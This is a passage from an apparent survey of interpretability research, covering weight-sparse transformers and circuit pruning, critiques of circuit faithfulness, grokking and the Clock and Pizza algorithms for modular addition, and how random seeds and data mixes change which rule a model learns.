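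*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) finds only the pieces that a model uses on a chosen set of texts, which takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties these pieces more closely to activations by treating each piece as a mechanism that reads one direction and writes another.

A more basic objection is that a model's mechanisms may not simply add up to its trained weights, as these methods require. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Olah and colleagues question this assumption and name APD as one of the methods that make it. If some weights are only interference, a decomposition must still assign them to some part, which may then look like a mechanism the model never uses.

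## Training with most weights at zero to make circuits readable

Decomposition methods deal with interference weights after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent them by training models in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. A neuron with few connections has little capacity to mix unrelated features, and a researcher can follow each connection by hand.

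### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow GPT-2's design, usually with eight layers, a width of 2,048 and attention heads of only 16 dimensions. After each AdamW step, the program keeps the k largest entries of every weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero:

W ← Top_k(W + ΔW)

where ΔW is the AdamW step. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, including the embeddings. In the sparsest models this is about one weight in 1,000.

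A weight at zero can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still computes a step for every weight. It stays nonzero if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight kept so far. Gao and colleagues set Adam's ε to 0.1, far above the usual 10⁻⁸. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 then moves by only about 1 per cent of the learning rate, which probably helps the more useful weights become nonzero again.

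Training starts with all weights non-zero, and the number of non-zero weights falls linearly to its target over the first half of the run. The learning rate includes a factor of 1/√(number of non-zero weights), so a model with a hundredth as many non-zero weights gets ten times the rate.

One part of the model stays dense, a 2,048 by 2,048 table of scores that adds token-pair statistics to the output so that the sparse weights don't have to store them. The table has 4.2 million entries, while the sparsest setting that Gao and colleagues compared has 0.9 million non-zero weights. It is still easy to read, because each entry concerns just two tokens.

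The training text is Python code that two OpenAI models generated. It consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code inspired by TinyStories and 25 billion tokens of more varied code.

### Pruning to a task circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The units they keep or remove are called nodes. A node can be a neuron, one of the 16 query, key or value channels in a head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel (one entry) of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

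The pruning program gives each node a number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node works as usual. Otherwise the program mean-ablates it, fixing it at its average over the training text. The program leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the τ values to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c is the price of a node. Because a tiny change in τ usually changes nothing, this objective has no useful gradient, and the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.

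For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times with different hyperparameters. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. They also let the program rescale the output logits, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified. They mainly measure circuit size by the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks.

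### How one model closes a string

One sparse model needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges to match a Python string's closing quotation mark to its opening one almost every time. The numbers below label particular channels and neurons.

1. The embedding of the opening token uses residual channel 207 for a double mark and channel 205 for a single mark.
2. In the first MLP, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and neuron 2790 reads channel 205. This takes two edges and gives one detector for each kind of mark.
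3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460, which takes four edges. Their effects on channel 985 have the same sign, so this channel responds to any opening mark. Their effects on channel 460 have opposite signs, so it is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
4. In layer 10 (this model is deeper than most of the others), head 82 computes a key from channel 985 and a value from channel 460, using two edges. The query at the final position is nearly constant, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening mark.
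5. The head writes the value to channel 83 through the ninth edge. A positive number there favours a double closing mark, and a negative number favours a single one.

The 12 nodes are the two neurons, the head's query, key and value channels, and seven reads or writes of the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they chose this example because it was unusually clean. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The query is therefore not quite constant on all text, but treating it as constant adds little to the loss.

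The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that a researcher could find such a circuit from the weights alone when there are so few connections.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A value channel in one head is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens and its output is an average:

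depth signal ∝ (opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far)

A later head predicts two closing brackets if this signal is above a threshold. The method works on short lists, but it relies on an average instead of counting depth, so the signal weakens as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80.

This explanation suggests two ways to fool the model. It should close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it should close a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an extra opening bracket. The complete model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because they come from testing the whole model on inputs that were not used for pruning.

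The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the simplified account omits 59 other channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits, all chosen for their apparent simplicity, so circuits for other tasks may well be harder to explain.

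### Smaller circuits and slower training

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges. Removing only the circuits from sparse models badly damaged performance on the tasks.

Counting edges favours sparse models, however. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them. If only 1 per cent of the weights were non-zero and these were placed at random, there would be one edge on average. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, avoided this problem by counting nodes in a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce circuit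 size, but comparing edge counts can exaggerate the reduction.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size made circuits smaller but raised the loss on ordinary code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and also lowered the loss, since training could spread the same number of connections over more neurons. Training on more text lowered the loss but usually made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

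The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. Graphics cards are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a data-centre card, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the card about 60 trillion. Scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks, so the card either multiplies all the zeros too or uses its slower units. With a hundred times as much computation, Thomas's 48-hour reproduction of GPT-2 small would take 200 days.

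### Bridges to a dense model

Most models that people want to understand are already trained and dense, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model to match a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Before each attention layer and each MLP, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into sparse-model activations, and a decoder converts them back.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge once and finish in the other. The mixed runs should give the same predictions as the dense model alone. Runs could switch back and forth in many more ways, but training covers only those with one crossing.

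They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models, each trained to match it. In the first sparse model, one channel records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second sparse model, they changed a channel that records whether a line should end in a colon, and the effect on the dense model was weaker.

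These are only two tests, on channels the researchers picked by hand. They show that a direction found in a sparse model can influence the dense model in the expected way. The tests did not compare the steps the two models use to compute the answer, so those steps may differ.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori's main concern was whether the model uses the circuits that pruning finds. To test this, he replaced a sensible task with a meaningless one. The original task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the new task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. On the original task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar loss.

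Pruning can do this because it has so many combinations to choose from, such as the roughly 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes from 1,000. If two parts of a model normally cancel each other, removing one produces an effect that the complete model never shows.

Normalization can also help a pruned model reach the right answer by amplifying the nodes that remain. Suppose a few nodes write 1 unit towards the right answer in a residual stream of length 50. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 5, the final normalization makes their contribution ten times as large. Drori prevented this by using the original model's normalization scales during pruning, and the circuits became much larger. These circuits generalized better in one model but worse in another, so the change doesn't solve the whole problem.

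He found similar discrepancies in circuits for sensible tasks. In the complete model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node detected questions after pruning, but its activity in the complete model did not distinguish questions from statements.

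The clearest failure concerned sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had opposite genders in every pruning example, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time on such sentences and 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender.

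Unlike the original method, Drori's pruning set removed nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on his post, who had apparently worked on the original method, praised the examples of nodes changing roles but said that mean ablation had generally given the smaller circuits in "our experiments". Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, much as VPD does with pieces of weight matrices.

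Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits did not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, which requires that a discarded node be able to take any value it has on ordinary text. In early tests, this standard was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They defended mean ablation partly by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That argument is reasonable for nodes chosen in advance, but the pruning program searches for the rare combinations that help.

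Drori's results therefore weaken the evidence from circuit size more than the evidence for the bracket circuit, which predicted mistakes in the complete model. He says they reveal a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training. He proposes comparing sparse and dense models again with a more faithful method, since the difference in circuit size could be smaller.

### Explaining weights one at a time

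Another way to avoid inventing a circuit is to remove only one weight and leave the rest of the model intact. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for a sample of non-zero MLP weights and examined when each one matters across ordinary text, without choosing a task first.

Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the next-token probabilities change most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, sees those places with eight tokens on either side and writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to predict them. For example, a function might return true if the current token is "import" or "from". The program then switches the weight on only where the function returns true and computes

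recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_off the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight on only where the function is true. The inverse is the same quantity with the weight on only where the function is false. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of the tokens. A random function that is true half the time would score about 0.5. The "import" function, a real example from the sparse Python model, had a recovery of 100 per cent and an inverse of 0, so the weight seems to matter only at those two words.

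Some functions might fit by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them on new text. The strictest test required a weight to have a high average score across ten more samples and to stand out clearly from the noise.

| Model | Original text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
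| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates in the middle column, 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. The later paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing, because it held whichever of four language models wrote the functions. The rates are less certain, since changing the language model moved them by as much as 30 percentage points. Even in the sparse Python model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters have an explanation, but this is true only if the zero weights count as explained. By that count, most parameters would have an explanation in any model with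 99 per cent of its weights at zero, even if none of the other weights could be explained.

Some failures may occur because the functions can't easily describe meaning or long-range context. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. Neuron 863's connection from channel 207 scored 0.99, but another of its inputs scored 0.00, so a neuron with a clear role in one circuit may still have connections that lack a simple explanation. Even a function with a perfect score describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

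### Sparse from the start or simplified later

Training a dense model normally and removing most of its weights at the end would take less compute. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this pruning on image classifiers. The remaining weights fell into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognizing each class were no smaller and shared just as many parts. The circuits did contain fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. If language models behave the same way, the weights have to be sparse during training, while the model can still reorganize its computation.

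Sparse training lets the neurons and channels themselves serve as the units of explanation. This avoids one of the main difficulties of later analysis, the need for a learned dictionary that might misrepresent the model. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum note from the project, describes the absence of interference weights as the method's big advantage. It lists having to train a special model as a downside, which the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

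Training with most weights at zero can be a worthwhile tradeoff for someone who wants a small model to study. It is much less useful for understanding GPT-2 small, because a readable sparse model may work differently and the bridges between sparse and dense models are still at an early stage. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary language models describe circuits as sparsely as the entries of sparse autoencoders do. If that holds widely, dense models already have some of the readability that Gao and colleagues obtained through sparse training.

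## How seeds and settings change the algorithm a model learns

The string and bracket circuits each come from one trained model. Another model with the same score may work differently, and its loss won't show whether it does. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in addition modulo a prime p, where a network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can easily test a network on all of them. A transformer with one layer can learn the task.

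### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. For division modulo 97, a network fit the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but took close to a million to get the unseen ones right. Power's team called this delayed generalization "grokking".

The usual explanation is that a network can fit the training examples either by memorizing them or by learning the rule. Memorizing happens faster, but it takes larger weights when there are more examples, while the rule takes weights of the same size however many there are. Once the network has memorized the examples, the loss is almost zero but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so the network gradually shifts from memorizing to using the rule.

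This explains why grokking depends on weight decay. Suppose weight decay is the only thing still changing the weights, and the rule takes over when their overall size has fallen from W₀ to W₁. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, this takes about

t ≈ ln(W₀ / W₁) / (ηλ)

steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a very strong weight decay of 2. At those settings, weights shrink to a tenth of their size in about 1,150 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 it would take 23,000 steps, longer than their whole runs of 20,000. The formula ignores the gradient, so it is only a rough guide.

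It also suggests that larger initial weights should lengthen the delay. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark tested this in *Omnigrok* (2023). They started a network that recognizes handwritten digits from unusually large weights and produced grokking, which doesn't normally occur on that task. On arithmetic tasks, they largely removed the delay by keeping the weights small.

The share of the table used for training matters because a network can easily memorize a few examples. With less training data, the delay gets longer, and with too little the network never learns the rule. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and chose a small modulus partly because this made training faster.

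Test accuracy rises suddenly, but the change inside the network is more gradual. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. They found that its components grew steadily while test accuracy was still poor, and that accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

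### Adding numbers as angles

The rule Nanda and colleagues described works like a clock face. The embedding places each number on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many steps around the circle separate a number from the next one. To add a and b, the network adds their angles using two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

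sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then compares the result with each possible answer c by taking a dot product with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives

logit(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

This is largest when c is the right answer. Going all the way around the circle returns to the same point, so the network never has to subtract p.

An example is 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6. The identities give (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine. That point is at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the next highest logits, for 1 and 3, are both 0.62.

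With p = 59, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.006, because the nearest wrong answer is 6.1 degrees away. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer is nearest. Networks therefore add the logits from several frequencies. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

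Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. It requires multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a linear layer can't do. They attribute the multiplication to attention, since an attention weight multiplies a value vector and both can depend on the input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) instead describes the Clock as a method in which the MLP multiplies its inputs.

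### Averaging the two numbers

Zhong and colleagues then replaced the learned attention with constant attention, which gives both positions the same weight whatever the numbers are. Attention could now only add the two embeddings, but the network still learned the task perfectly, using a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza starts from the same circle and takes the midpoint of the two numbers:

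(E_a + E_b) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. For example, 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 7. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 51.4 degrees, and the midpoint for 3 + 6 is at 231.4 degrees, exactly opposite. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

The MLP can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because

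|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most 0.17. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit is then

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle, as the logits for the modulo-7 example show:

| Possible answer | Clock, both sums | Pizza, 1 + 1 | Pizza, 3 + 6 |
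|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. When the modulus is a prime above 2, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites cause almost the same trouble. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network was 32.8 per cent accurate when they kept only one circle in its embeddings and 91.4 per cent accurate when they kept three.

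### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Both networks answer every question correctly, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures. One is gradient symmetry, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are the same. In the Clock, the gradient for each embedding depends on the other embedding, so the two gradients usually differ.

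The other measure, distance irrelevance, concerns the correct answer's logit:

q = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

q is 0 if the correct answer's logit depends only on a − b, as in the Pizza, and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so q would be zero divided by zero. The value of q for a Clock therefore depends on the irregularities of real networks.

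| Network | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Learned attention (Clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |

They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

To see which settings lead to which method, they mixed learned and constant attention:

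M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M is the matrix of learned attention weights, J is a matrix of ones, and α is between 0 and 1. In one-layer transformers of width 128, low values of α gave Pizzas and high values gave Clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider models the change came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a model strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. If so, a wide enough model could learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention, and they found one at width 1,024 after several tries. That it took several tries suggests the seed matters there too.

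Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using the Clock on certain circles and the Pizza on others, and one network that ended as a Clock had shown a Pizza-like pattern early in training. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular embeddings a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The test required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves, so some networks that failed it may still have used trigonometry. Others had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

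### Two algorithms or one?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one scheme. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives a way to find a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14.

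A network can do something similar with frequencies when the modulus is prime and can't be split into factors like this. At frequency 17 modulo 59, numbers 7 apart are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron that is active when the answer is 20 is therefore also active for 13 and 27. At frequency 3, the neighbours of 20 are 0 and 40. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of neighbours, and 20 is the only number in both sets.

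McCracken and colleagues prove that a small number of frequencies is usually enough. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus n, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

An even chance of a lead of at least 10 per cent of the highest possible score requires four frequencies at n = 59 and eight at n = 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that divide it, as the remainder theorem would suggest.

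One-layer networks that receive each number as a separate input, with no trained embedding, use every available frequency, about n/2 of them. With a trained embedding or another layer, they use only a handful. The scheme doesn't explain this difference, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why it occurs.

A more direct challenge to the Clock comes from Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They looked at what enters the neurons just after attention. If attention has already multiplied the two embeddings, as in the Clock, the neurons should receive a point at angle w(a + b). Instead they found neurons whose input is close to

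cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is a fixed shift for each neuron. The right-hand side contains the Pizza's distance factor, so these neurons respond most strongly when a and b are close together.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this pattern in networks with learned attention as well as constant attention, including the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For one frequency of that network, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc like the Pizza's. They also trained 703 networks across four architectures (an appendix gives the number as 703 per architecture) and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the results for learned and constant attention were only 0.02 apart, and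 both were about 0.1 from those for a network that adds the embeddings and passes them to an MLP.

Only one of the four architectures looked different. It joins the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them, so its neurons can give a and b different shifts. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, which preserves the positions of both numbers. Adding the coordinates of a and b flattens the torus into the Pizza's disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a special case.

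They conclude that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. The evidence is convincing for the mechanism Zhong and colleagues described, in which attention does the multiplication, because it includes the original Clock network. But the networks' outputs still differ. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, while distance made no difference for the learned-attention network. The two networks seem to take the same first step and then differ in how much the distance factor affects the output.

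Whether to call this one algorithm or two depends partly on what the description is for. The remainder scheme explains why a few frequencies are enough in very different networks, but it doesn't predict which questions a network will get wrong if some of its circles are removed. The old distinction is still useful for that.

### Training only the embeddings

Training doesn't have to build all of this machinery. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas trained only some of the weights and left the rest at their random initial values. With two layers and a width of 1,024, these models reached a median accuracy of 100 per cent across ten seeds on unseen sums modulo 199. At width 16, the median was 1.3 per cent, barely above guessing, whereas fully trained models of that width reached 97.2 per cent.

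This worked only when both the embeddings and the unembedding were trained. Training the unembedding alone gave 47.9 per cent accuracy on the training sums but only 0.4 per cent on unseen ones. Training the embeddings alone gave 68.3 and 1.2 per cent.

The trained embeddings again formed circles. Zhong and Andreas explain the result as subspace selection: a wide random network already computes many functions in different directions of its activations, and training finds embeddings that use the right ones. They call the solution Clock-like because its distance irrelevance was 0.88. That label is doubtful, because the solution's gradient symmetry was also 0.88, much closer to the Pizza network's 0.99 than to the Clock network's 0.33.

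### Word order or grammatical structure

In modular addition, the competing methods all give the right answers. Language models can also learn rules that agree on every training example but give different answers on new ones. For example, to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the question "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", a model could move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause.

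The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The structural rule moves the main auxiliary, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model therefore scores 100 per cent on such sentences if it follows the structural rule and 0 if it follows the word-order rule.

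Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 words, using 50 seeds for each set of training data. All the question examples fitted both rules. The models also had to copy statements, and only the statements differed between the sets. Some statements contained a clause in the middle of another clause, like "who doesn't sing" above. Linguists call this centre embedding.

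Every model scored 100 per cent on new ambiguous questions. None of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the structural rule without any centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues explain this by the distance between a subject and its verb. In simple sentences the two are close, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb. When a clause separates them, the model has to track which subject belongs to which verb.

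Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. Many runs also switched back and forth during training, which Qin and colleagues measured with the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) Σₜ |accₜ − accₜ₋₁|

where T is the number of checkpoints. Runs with a low TV ended at either 0 or 100 per cent, whatever the data mix. Runs with a high TV often ended somewhere in between, so their final score partly reflects when training happened to stop. The variety of sentence structures mattered as well. With very few structures, models memorized particular patterns instead of learning either rule.

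A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave a similar result. The verb has to agree with its subject, but the training examples also fit a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. When 5 per cent of the sentences had centre embedding, models from most seeds did worse than chance on simple test sentences where the subject and the nearest noun differed in number. As the share rose to 50 per cent, models from most seeds learned to use the subject.

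These experiments identify a rule from a model's answers, so two models that score 100 per cent might still work differently inside.

### Sudden jumps and two-peaked results

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of split to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so if runs either succeed or fail, the result can jump from failure to success from one size to the next even though the probability of success has changed only gradually.

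Suppose successful runs score 95 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two model sizes. The average score rises from 41 to 59 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 36 per cent chance of seeing a 90-point rise, a 16 per cent chance of seeing a 90-point fall, and a 48 per cent chance of seeing no change.

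Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks by training hundreds of models at each size. For addition, they trained models with 200 seeds per size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they had the models write the digits in reverse order and marked the digits' positions. At many sizes the scores formed two groups, one very low and one much higher. With the width fixed, runs first succeeded at three layers. The most common score jumped only in larger models, while the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent rose more steadily.

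For a counting task, 250 models of each size were trained from different seeds on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested on sequences of 60. Every one-layer model failed the longer test despite near-perfect scores at the training length. About 25 per cent of the models with two layers and a width of 512 also failed. A researcher who trained only three models of that size would have about a 42 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

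Making the counting models wider at a fixed depth first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs got steadily better with width.

The split also appears in the question task, where Zhao and colleagues trained models from 80 seeds for each setting. When centre-embedded sentences made up 10 per cent of the copied statements, average accuracy jumped from near 0 to 80 per cent. Some seeds scored 0 and the rest scored between 80 and 100, so at least four-fifths of the runs must have been in the upper group. Even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, some seeds still learned the word-order rule. When the share was 90 per cent, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100 and some scored 0, so the larger models followed a rule more consistently but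 did not all follow the same one.

Critics of "emergent" abilities have argued that sudden jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring. If a model must get 40 digits right in a row, a steady improvement on each digit can look abrupt. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes smoothly, and the results still fell into two groups. Ordinary training loss doesn't show such a split. In a related experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with about 500 million parameters, the training losses from 80 seeds formed a smooth distribution with one peak. So the modest seed noise that Thomas measured in his test losses doesn't show how much an ability like this can vary.

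That experiment is also the main evidence beyond artificial tasks. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the model further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the right format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them did at least about as well as guessing. Resetting two layers randomises less of the model than training from scratch with a new seed. The results show that two-peaked outcomes can produce sudden jumps, but not that they caused the jumps reported for large models.

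### Changing what forms during training

As with induction heads, a structure that appears just before a new ability isn't necessarily its cause. Ablation shows whether the finished model uses the structure, but the model might have learned the ability without it if the structure had never formed. A stronger test is to change when the structure forms, or prevent it from forming, and measure the effect on the ability.

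Angelica Chen and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), using models like BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words. Early in training, some attention heads suddenly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The models' grasp of grammar improved soon afterwards. To test the connection, they added a term to the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

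A positive λ discourages these connections and a negative λ encourages them. Suppressing them throughout training made the models worse at grammar. Suppressing them briefly and then allowing them to form produced better models than ordinary training, which suggests that the connections compete with other useful things a model could learn.

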